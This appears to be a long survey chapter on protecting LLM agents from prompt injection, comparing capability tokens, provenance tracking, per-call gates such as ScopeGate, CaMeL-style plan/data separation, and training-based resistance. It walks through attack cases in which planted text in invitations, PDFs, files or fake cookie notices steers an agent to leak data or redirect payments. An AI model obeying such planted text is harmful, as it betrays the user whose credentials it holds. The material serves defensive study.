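Capabilities prevent attacks that depend on what Rajani and colleagues call explicit designation, in which the attacker has to give the deputy a reference to the target. The attacker at Tymshare would have needed a capability for the billing file. But they don't prevent attacks by implicit designation, in which the deputy can get the reference on its own and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. For example, a web server with a legitimate capability to write to a database may copy an attacker's text into it, or an attacker may control a setting that determines which of two values a program writes.

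They prove that capabilities prevent every attack if neither the privileged code nor the memory it starts with contains a reference to a protected location the attacker wants to change. Code marked as deliberate is exempt. They acknowledge that these restrictions would make their language useless for almost all practical purposes.

Their alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each value according to whose data influenced it and blocks writes of attacker-influenced values to protected locations. A simple version tracks values as the program copies them. A full version also tracks the program's choices, so it detects when an attacker's setting decides which value the program writes. The full version prevents all confused deputy attacks in their language, with no restrictions on the program.

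The table shows how the methods handled some of their examples. "No guarantee" means that the program does not meet the conditions under which the method is proven to work.

| Example | Capabilities | Simple tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: the caller names the billing file as the output | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Attack: the caller supplies a value for a protected location | No guarantee | Stopped | Stopped |
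| Attack: the caller controls a choice between two values | No guarantee | No guarantee | Stopped |
| Harmless: a program copies a less trusted value to a more trusted location | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Harmless: a less trusted setting controls a choice | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |

Full tracking is the safest option, but it also blocks more harmless work than any other. It could block even more for an agent, because anything a language model writes may depend on everything it has read. Applied strictly, full tracking would stop Maya's agent from editing her calendar at all once it had read a stranger's invitation. CaMeL and similar systems are designed to avoid this by separating the plan from the data.

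The hostile invitation is an attack by implicit designation. The agent already has permission to edit Maya's meetings, and the stranger influences which edits it makes. Most indirect prompt injections against agents that act with a user's credentials work this way, so the 2016 result shows a serious limit on how well capabilities can protect these agents. The proofs cover unauthorised changes but not leaks of private data.

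### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses leaks in systems where agents hand parts of a task to other agents. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent gives the formatting to a worker agent. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the worker to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address.

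DelegateGuard gives each agent a capability with seven parts:

$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle$$

Here $h$ is the holder, $p$ the purpose, $L$ the permitted data labels, $O$ the permitted operations and $S$ the permitted destinations. $d$ is how many more times agents may pass the authority on, and $r$ records whether someone has revoked it. A monitor outside the model checks every action that moves data. It allows an action only if the holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination all fit the capability, and no one has revoked that capability or any capability it was derived from.

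An agent can give another agent no more authority than it has itself. The formatting worker receives a capability that lets it send output only in the reply to the user, so the monitor blocks anything it tries to send to the outside address.

The researchers built five office workflows, covering email, calendars, contracts, code review and customer records. In each, they planted text meant to make a worker send data outside, give itself broader authority or act after the user had cancelled the task. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 tests, respectively. The monitor blocked every one, as it would if it worked correctly, because each action fell outside the worker's grant. The result mainly shows that these models' own refusals gave little protection.

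A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the authority the worker already had. The attacker might misstate the purpose, leave off a data label, pass a secret through another agent's memory or post it somewhere permitted but visible to outsiders. The researchers compared DelegateGuard with unrestricted execution and three other defences: an allowlist that permits a fixed set of destinations, label-flow control that restricts where each kind of data may go, and an output monitor that blocks any message containing a known secret. They also ran all five setups through complete workflows.

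| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Harmless actions blocked, of 5 | Leak rate in full workflows | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 73% | 100% |
| Allowlist | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Label-flow control | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

A simple allowlist of destinations therefore prevented as many leaks as the full capability system. In ten additional tests, DelegateGuard blocked every improper action, while the allowlist permitted them all. In five of these tests, a worker tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to an approved destination.

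These results also depend on a well-chosen initial grant. A trusted component called the adapter turns the user's task into that grant, using templates in the prototype. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded. The monitor still worked correctly, but it was enforcing a bad policy. An overly broad purpose instead blocked all the legitimate work.

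### Leaks to a permitted destination

All three of DelegateGuard's leaks in the harder test came from code review, where the worker had permission to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose a monitor decides whether to allow an action from its holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and history of delegation, but ignores the content and length of the message.
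2. Choose a destination that the monitor permits and outsiders can observe, and a harmless message that the monitor would let through.
3. Replace the harmless text with a secret and keep everything else the same. The monitor sees no difference, so it permits the secret too.
4. An outsider reads the secret at the destination.

This argument rules out fixes such as more detailed purposes or shorter delegation chains, which can't help if the monitor never inspects the message.

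The proof assumes that the secret and the harmless message carry the same labels. In the harder test, the untrusted worker declared its own labels and could omit one, although elsewhere in the design the software that supplies the data declares them. With reliable labels, a monitor could stop any secret whose label the grant didn't allow at that destination. The result would then apply only to secrets with an allowed label. The code-review workflow also had this problem, because its grant allowed details of an undisclosed vulnerability to go into a visible comment.

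All of DelegateGuard's leaks disappeared when the researchers treated every permitted destination as private, but 36 of 84 attacks succeeded when they tested three more workflows with visible destinations. They recommend combining capabilities with a check on content and an explicit decision about what the agent may disclose. This is hard to do well. Their own output monitor blocked four of five legitimate messages, even though it could look for a marker planted in the secret, which real secrets lack.

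### Choosing among several capabilities

Some supporters make a stronger claim for capabilities. Surapani and colleagues write that if a program can use only the references it holds, untrusted content cannot borrow unrelated authority and "the confused deputy cannot arise". This describes the compiler well, because its code determines which capability it uses for each file. But a language model with one capability for reading private files and another for posting in public chooses between them by reading text. If an attacker wrote some of that text, it could lead the model to post private files using only the capabilities it already holds.

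*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results as an issue in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to use the attacker's repository instead. The model reads the request, the PDF and the tool's instructions together, so text from any of them can end up as the repository's name. The same error could happen without an attacker if the model mistook a table heading for the repository's name.

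A capability for creating issues wouldn't prevent this unless it named the repository. Surapani and colleagues themselves warn that a capability for a whole email service still gives too much authority. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with capabilities, likewise distinguishes between permission to request an operation and whether the operation belongs to the current task.

Developers sometimes use "capability" more loosely, to mean a tool that an agent can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three software kits for building agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three could limit which tools an agent used, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised. An agent with permission to issue refunds could therefore choose the amount and the recipient.

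Supporters reply that an agent should hold very few capabilities at once. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a proposal from the security vendor Semgrep, would have agents request capabilities for each task rather than for a whole session. An agent summarising quarterly reports would receive permission to read one folder for a few minutes. If a report contained an instruction to delete files, the agent would lack the capability to do so. The same approach would have stopped the GitHub demonstration, because reading a public project's issues required neither access to private repositories nor permission to open a pull request.

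This is a good reply for narrow tasks, but it is weaker when a task legitimately combines private data, strangers' text and a way to send messages. An assistant that answers Maya's email needs all three.

In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) accept that narrow capabilities are not enough if an attacker can choose the values in a legitimate call. For each approved call, their system issues a signed capability that expires within seconds or minutes. It also checks where sensitive values came from, and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text.

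In one controlled scenario, the system issued four capabilities where an ordinary agent would have had eight. It was also tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

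These figures don't measure the benefit of fewer capabilities alone, because the full system also checked values and enforced other rules. The researchers wrote its policies after reading the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, though they didn't adjust them to the attacks. A company would have to write equally good policies for tasks it couldn't see in advance. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o used values that the policy didn't protect, and others only required the model to write something in its answer.

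Zheng and colleagues go further and assign every part of a capability to one source. In their example, only the user's request can supply the repository's name, while the PDFs can supply the tables' contents. Their checker wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from existing benchmarks. When they merged the sources into a single trusted context, it accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. The comparison supports their diagnosis, but they haven't yet tested the checker against complete attacks on working agents or against attackers who adapt to the system.

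Both systems add a form of provenance tracking to capabilities, which fits what Rajani and colleagues proved. Like other provenance tracking, they have trouble when a legitimate task depends on outside data. If Maya asks her agent to pay the invoice in an email, the account number has to come from the email. A strict rule would refuse the payment, while an exception for invoices could let a false one through.

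### Services that accept only ordinary tokens

A well-designed capability is of little use if the receiving service can't read it. Birgisson and colleagues observed in 2014 that online services relied almost entirely on bearer tokens, which give full authority to anyone who holds them. Ordinary OAuth access tokens still work this way, and Veski and colleagues note that existing services expect a token that names a single identity. Maya can't limit her mail token to one recipient unless her mail provider checks that limit.

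The lack of an agreed format makes adoption harder. Madden (2024) lists the absence of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. The Eclipse Foundation hosts a specification for Biscuit and software for several programming languages, but no service has to accept the tokens as a result.

Madden also describes how to use macaroons with OAuth. A token's holder can add OAuth's own limits, such as a narrower scope or an earlier expiry, as caveats. Some services check a token's permissions by querying the authorization server, and the response can take the caveats into account. Such a service could enforce the new limits without supporting macaroons itself. But it could enforce only the kinds of limit it already supports, and an ordinary mail scope can't specify a recipient's address.

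Semgrep proposes that services adopt capabilities gradually. They would first advertise the capabilities they offer, then accept them without requiring them, and finally refuse any call without one. Services that can't change would sit behind wrappers that signal weaker protection. While capabilities are optional, a call without one would still work with the agent's ordinary permissions, so a misled agent could get around the limits by leaving the capability out.

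A company can get most of the benefit sooner by placing a gateway between its agents and the services they use, as Suresh and Gao do for MCP servers. The gateway holds the ordinary tokens, accepts only narrow capabilities from agents and forwards the calls that pass its checks. In their tests, each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond. The agent must have no other route to the service, so Tran-Truong and colleagues would also block workers from opening their own network connections. The gateway is itself a deputy, because it holds broad permissions and acts on agents' requests. An error in its checks could let an agent use permissions it was not given, as Tymshare's customer did through the compiler.

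## The view that fixed rules must check what the model does

A gateway can keep credentials away from an agent, but something still has to decide which of the agent's calls to forward. Supporters of fixed rules want ordinary software to decide, because they expect the model to sometimes follow an attacker's text. The software checks the model's actions against rules that the text can't change.

The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, took this position in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, contrasts the remedies for the two attacks. If a website looks up customers by surname, for example, developers prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database puts whatever the visitor typed into the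 gap but never runs it as a command.

Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore instructions inside it. These measures make the attack harder but don't rule it out, because the model still receives a single sequence of text and predicts what comes next.

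He concludes that developers can repair a classical confused deputy but not a language model, which is "inherently confusable". Designers should assume that anyone who can get text to the model can use every tool the model can call, and should limit the harm with safeguards that don't rely on a model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

"Inherently" is a strong word, since future models might keep instructions and data apart. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become better at this but are still very far from reliable. The argument for limits holds even if attacks only work sometimes, because attackers can try again. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing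 grade" in security for this reason. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred succeeded.

### Privileges that drop when the model reads

The NCSC endorses a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". A stranger can send Maya an invitation but can't edit her meetings. After reading the invitation, her scheduling agent couldn't edit them either, so the attack on her calendar would fail.

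Abadi and Fournet (2003) worked out a similar rule for ordinary programs in *Access Control based on Execution History*, which studied trusted code that calls untrusted code. Java and Microsoft's .NET already handled part of the confused deputy problem through stack inspection. When a program tried something sensitive, the system checked all the routines still in progress and allowed the action only if every one of them was entitled to take it. But it did not check routines that had already finished, even if they had left something dangerous behind.

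In one of their examples, a trusted program calls an outside routine and then deletes a file. The routine has no right to delete files, but it can change which file the program deletes. Stack inspection ignores the routine because it has finished by the time the program deletes the file.

Abadi and Fournet's remedy takes account of everything that has run. Let $R$ be the program's current rights and $S(c)$ the rights that the system assigned to a piece of code $c$ before it ran. Running $c$ reduces the current rights to

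$$R' = R \cap S(c)$$

The outside routine can't delete files, so after it runs the program can't either, unless trusted code explicitly restores the right.

Like the finished routine, an email in a model's context can still influence what the agent does next. The two rules also have a similar drawback. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann point out that history-based control is safe but may block authorised code. Under a strict privilege drop, Maya couldn't have her agent read the invitation and then move another meeting to make room for it.

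In Abadi and Fournet's design, trusted code can restore lost rights, but only those the code itself holds, and a programmer decides where that is safe. A model that has read the stranger's text shouldn't make that decision, because the text may have misled it. The surrounding software could ask Maya instead, or give her request to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the invitation.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a looser principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The agent can still act, provided the text doesn't determine the action.

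The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees. In one of the strictest, a customer service model picks from a fixed menu of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never reads the result. In a more permissive design, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data. If Maya asks it to email today's schedule to her boss, a hostile calendar entry can change the wording of the email but can't add a second email or choose another recipient.

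### Offering a tool and approving a call

Mellafe Zuvic's audit found that LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit can limit an agent's tools but by default don't check whether the values in a call are authorized. The missing control is per-call authorization, a check outside the model of whether each tool call, with its actual values, is allowed.

The audit followed the path from the model's output to the tool in published versions of each kit:

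- LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks that the values have the right form, and runs it. Developers can add a step for human approval, but by default no rule can refuse a call because of its values.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's values.
- Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and uses a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and other details as the model supplied them.

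Checking the form of a value doesn't help much here, because an attacker's account number looks like anyone else's. The kits leave authorization to the developers who use them, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that this is a reportable flaw in any of the kits. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

### One payout call through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools. In the main demonstration, a simulated misled model asks to change a merchant's payout account to "acct_ATTACKER_999". Through LangChain's default path, the call succeeded and changed the account in a mock payment system. ScopeGate handled the same call as follows:

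1. It looked for the tool in the operator's policy. The policy covered changes to the payout account, so the call went on to the next check.
2. It compared the new account with the policy's list of verified accounts, which contained only "acct_MERCHANT_001". The attacker's account wasn't on the list, so ScopeGate refused the call and the tool never ran.

A call with verified values may go through two more checks. If it moves money, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set maximum. Some actions also need an idempotency key, an identifier from trusted software that lets a service recognise a repeated request. This prevents a looping agent from paying the same refund many times. ScopeGate blocks any call that fails a check or causes an error.

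None of the 48 prepared attacks got through, including those that used account names with lookalike characters or amounts in unexpected formats. One of these tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because a computer doesn't treat it as greater than any limit. Fixed rules can have bugs too, but a developer can find and fix this kind.

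In another test, a language model received the reason for each refusal and used it to plan the next attempt. Over 40 rounds it attempted 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. A companion comparison of 27 models found that they differ widely in how often they attempt such calls, but ScopeGate applies the same policy to every model.

The evidence that ScopeGate does not block legitimate calls is weaker. It allowed all ten harmless calls in the main control test, but a gate that blocked one legitimate call in five would still pass a test of that size about 11% of the time. The payments were simulated, and the same researcher designed the gate and the tests.

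Meta's planned repair to its account recovery system is also a per-call check, since it compares the requested email address with the one on file. Such a rule is easy to write when the correct value is already in a database. A merchant with one payout account can list it once, but a company that pays new suppliers every week has to keep updating its list. Mellafe Zuvic adds that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an attacker who could change the policy wouldn't need to get past it.

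### CaMeL on one email task

ScopeGate checks values without tracking where they came from. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in March 2025, tracks the origin of every value and keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" design, which used one model to plan and another to read untrusted text.

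Willison explains CaMeL with a short task. Suppose Maya asks her agent to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model reads Maya's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, with instructions to fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record its source and who may read it.
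3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model. The address came from the email, so it inherits the email's labels.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter gives the proposed call, its values and their labels to a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call. In this example, the policy allows the agent to send mail only to trusted addresses.
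6. If Bob's address is trusted, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask Maya to approve the address.

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward all of Maya's mail to a stranger. The planning model never reads them, and its program has no step for forwarding mail. The quarantined model reads them but can't send anything. This division fits the NCSC's rule, because the model that reads strangers' text has no privileges.

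A subtler attack would make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. The plan would be unchanged, but the reminder would go to the stranger. Willison's original design was open to this attack. CaMeL's labels show that the address came from an email, so the policy can stop the call or refer it to Maya.

This tracking is a form of information-flow control, which uses the origin of data to restrict what it may influence or where software may send it. The label for who may read the data protects confidential information in the same way. If Maya asked the agent to send Bob a file he wasn't allowed to read, a policy could block it even though his address was trusted.

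CaMeL's first results came from the AgentDojo benchmark, where it completed 67% of tasks, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). Those tests recorded two successful attacks, although Schmidt Sciences, which funded some of the work, says CaMeL fended off all known prompt injection attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes both successes. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a document, which the attacker had altered. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted this as a success for the attacker.

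### Later tests of CaMeL and its successors

Other researchers have since found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a variable to "true", then changes it to "false" if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so CaMeL never labels it as secret. If a later step sends an email only when the variable is true, the recipient learns that the balance is high.

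They built a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and used a proof checker to prove that such leaks can't occur, except that whether a program finishes can leak a limited amount of information. Their agent, Randori, can "endorse" untrusted data, explicitly treating it as trusted, when a task requires this, and reviewers can see each endorsement in the plan. They ran the agent on 144 combinations of banking task and attack, three times with each of three models, and attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs.

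*FIDES*, another system from 2025, has its planning model choose one action at a time and hides the results of earlier actions from it. It can let the model see results with very few possible values, such as yes or no, because an attacker can't do much with them. Its designers left this option off in their tests.

CaMeL has had low completion rates in several recent comparisons. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared an adapted version with a system that lets the model choose its next action as it works. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies switched on. They also cite results on tasks in the messaging service Slack from the designers of TypeGuard, which checks an agent's generated code against security rules.

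| Tasks | Successful attacks on CaMeL | Tasks CaMeL completed | Tasks the newer system completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo (*SecureClaw*) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 (SecureClaw) |
| Banking (Garby and colleagues) | None in completed runs | 18 of 48 | About twice as many (Randori) |
| Slack (TypeGuard's designers) | Not given | 7 of 21 | 8 of 21 (TypeGuard) |

The teams that made these comparisons had built competing systems and had to adapt CaMeL to their own test setups. The models, policies and prompts also differed from those in the original study, so the fall from 67% doesn't show that CaMeL became worse. But three separate teams found that it completed fewer than 40% of tasks, a serious drawback for a general assistant.

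### Where the lost tasks come from

Part of the loss comes from planning without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can choose its next step after reading a search result, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for a result it will never receive. Without a description of the output's format, that code may fail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds descriptions of each tool's output, which a developer has to write only once.

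The loss in task completion seems to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks that a main agent divides among specialised agents. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

The same study also used a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent copied untrusted text into another's instructions, and a modified version of CaMeL that prevents this stopped them all. However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark could not show a security benefit for that model. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt.

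Their figures leave out another drawback, because they ran CaMeL without policies on its data. The plan alone can stop many attacks. In 97 of Garby and colleagues' 144 banking combinations, the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the plan already contained the kind of action the attacker wanted, so stopping the attack could depend on checking the data. Switching on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

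A more capable planning model may not recover those tasks. TypeGuard completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its designers observed that many tasks require data to move in ways "that no secure policy would admit". If Maya asks her agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the email has to influence the agent's actions, however well the agent plans.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to protect this way. The planning model can't look at the screen, so it has to prepare for every window or pop-up that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), plans for such tasks averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. The paper's system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday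 computer tasks.

Another drawback is speed. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences, partly because it writes long programs. Tallam and Miller suggest reusing plans for common requests and extracting values from structured data with ordinary code. They say that together these changes cut delays by up to half in their internal tests.

### Chrome's browsing agent

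Google's Chrome browser uses a less strict combination of rules and models. Its agent can, for example, collect a recipe's ingredients from one website and put them in a shopping cart on another. Chrome's planning model, unlike CaMeL's, reads the pages the agent visits, so a hostile page can influence its plans. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several limits on what the agent can do if that happens.

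Chrome's design mainly limits the agent by origin, which is roughly the website a page comes from. For each task, it keeps one set of origins the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. If the task is to buy ingredients, these sets might include the recipe site and the shop but not the user's bank. A hostile recipe could then still mislead the agent, but the agent could not reach the bank account.

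Fixed rules apply to some actions whatever the model has decided:

- The agent can't visit a web address that the model has made up unless the address is already known and public. Otherwise, the model could put private data in the address and send it to an attacker, much as EchoLeak did with the address of an image.
- The agent must ask the user before visiting a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services.
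- It must also ask before signing in with a saved password, and the model never sees the password.

Other decisions depend on a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, which was partly inspired by CaMeL and vetoes proposed actions that don't serve the user's request. It receives a description of each action but not the web page, so hidden text on the page can't reach it directly. A variant of the critic also decides whether a new site is relevant enough for the agent to visit, so a model helps set the boundary that the browser can reliably enforce.

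Google's first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Parker explains that it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how people used the agent. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same approach for businesses that use Chrome's "auto browse" feature. An employer's access rules also apply to the agent, so it can't export data that the employee isn't allowed to export.

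Google tests these defences with automatically generated hostile websites and offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who break them. Neither article gives an attack success rate or a figure for lost tasks, so Chrome's protection can't be compared with CaMeL's. Chrome matters as evidence because a major company has found some fixed limits practical enough for a widely used browser.

### The work of writing rules

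CaMeL's designers acknowledge that people have to write and maintain its policies. Willison says that asking ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous", and admits that he hasn't fully mastered Amazon's permission system. In a company, specialists could write the rules, but Tallam and Miller warn that hundreds of tools would need hundreds of policies, with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

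They propose sorting actions by risk. An agent could read openly available company data after a basic check. Moving a file into a shared folder would need a quick confirmation if any of the details came from an untrusted source. Sending money or email outside the company would need full checks and more than one form of approval. This would reduce the number of approval prompts, which would lower the risk of consent fatigue. Companies could also apply the same rules across tools, such as one that keeps documents within the company's domain.

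Some rules can't be checked one call at a time. A company might require its security agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. An agent breaks this rule by skipping a ticket, so checking each call separately wouldn't catch it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to check the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. A program called a model checker explores the paths the plan could take. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan.

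CaMeLoT can also use a language model to translate a plain English request into formal rules. This would save work, but it conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's condition that no rule should come from a model. Nikolaou and colleagues' approach is safer than letting an agent write its own rules after reading its email. The rules for a task come from the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, so a hidden instruction in an email couldn't change them. The model could still translate the request incorrectly, and the checker would then enforce the wrong rule.

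### Attacks that stay within the rules

An attacker can sometimes get what they want without breaking any rule. Both successful attacks on Randori used the same banking task, in which the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request, and the agent endorsed the file, as it was designed to do. Garby and colleagues blocked the attack by removing the agent's ability to endorse data, but the agent could then no longer complete some legitimate tasks.

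A plan can also leave an attacker too many choices. When a task said to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL's planning model, which had not read the file, wrote a program with an option for each available tool. With CaMeL's policies switched off, an attacker who controlled the file's text could choose any of those tools.

Foerster and colleagues call a related attack branch steering. Their plans for using a web browser included a routine for closing cookie notices. An attacker could place an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent would click on it and go to a malicious website. The approved plan included this click, and it is hard to write a policy against it because the action is only a click at a point on the screen, which could close a notice or open a dangerous page.

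The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen. They also designed attacks against both checks. Fake notices could mislead a check of the page's code, and small changes to an image could make the first model give an answer that looked plausible to the second.

Defenders of fixed rules reply that these attacks are much narrower than an ordinary prompt injection. A false payment file can redirect a payment the user asked for, but it can't make the agent search the user's email or change a password if the plan has no such step. Garby and colleagues also note that four independently built systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, failed to stop almost the same few attacks. They take this as a sign that the remaining attacks mark the limit of information-flow control rather than a weakness in any one design.

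Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that agents won't be able to do some tasks. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. For instance, an agent that looks for invoices could give each file to a separate model that can answer only yes or no. Malicious instructions in a file could make that model wrongly count the file as an invoice, but they couldn't make the agent send other files to a stranger.

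A yes or no isn't enough for an agent that pays invoices. A list of verified accounts like ScopeGate's would block payment to an attacker's account even if the agent had endorsed a false invoice. But it would also block the first payment to every new supplier until someone outside the agent's control had checked the account.

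## The view that better-trained models will resist misuse

Companies that develop language models hope to train agents to judge whose instructions count. A clerk who pays invoices can often spot a false one without a list of verified accounts, because the amount looks odd or a long-standing supplier suddenly wants the money sent somewhere new. On this view, a model can learn similar judgement, so Maya's scheduling agent would read the hostile invitation, tell her about the meeting and leave her guest lists alone.

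If training made models resist misuse reliably, it would cover cases that fixed rules can't handle. Nobody would have to write a policy for every tool, and an agent could follow a recipe while ignoring an instruction in it about which payment card to use. The agent might also question a false invoice that a rule would let through.

### How a model learns to rank instructions

Training starts from a ranking of sources. The software around the model labels each piece of text as coming from the company that runs the agent, the user or a tool. The company's instructions usually outrank the user's, and text that arrives through a tool, such as an email, has no authority of its own. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI defines a direct attack as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions and an indirect attack as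 one that arrives through a tool.

To the model, the labels are just more input, so it has to learn to respect them. To prepare a model for something like Maya's invitation, a developer could train it as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a request to list tomorrow's meetings and a calendar with an instruction planted in one of the entries.
2. The model produces an answer or a tool call.
3. A scoring program rewards the model for listing the meetings and penalises it for obeying the planted instruction.
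4. The training process makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, then repeats the exercise with other tasks and attacks.

The examples also have to include outside instructions that the user wants followed, such as the steps in a recipe. Otherwise, the model could earn a high score by ignoring all outside instructions.

How well a trained model resists misuse depends heavily on where the planted attacks used in training come from. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two research defences, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, that train models on attacks generated in advance. A model trained this way may learn to recognise only those attacks. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play and rewarded it for finding attacks. In self-play, models improve by competing with each other, so the attacks can become harder to resist as the defence improves.

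Developers report progress against prompt injection but do not claim to have solved it. In late 2025, Anthropic reported "significant progress" in protecting its browser agent. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the company had reduced the attack success rate to 1%, which it described as a meaningful risk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded that December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, a view close to the NCSC's position.

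### Attack rates for recent models

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, and they have improved quickly. Three of its releases in a row set a company record on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result of any model. Opus 5 beat it in July, and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 Anthropic's most robust model yet on the benchmark.

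The table shows rates that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026.

| Model | Setting | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, single attempts | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
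| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks | Attacks generated by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | Average across OpenAI's test environments | 3.77% |

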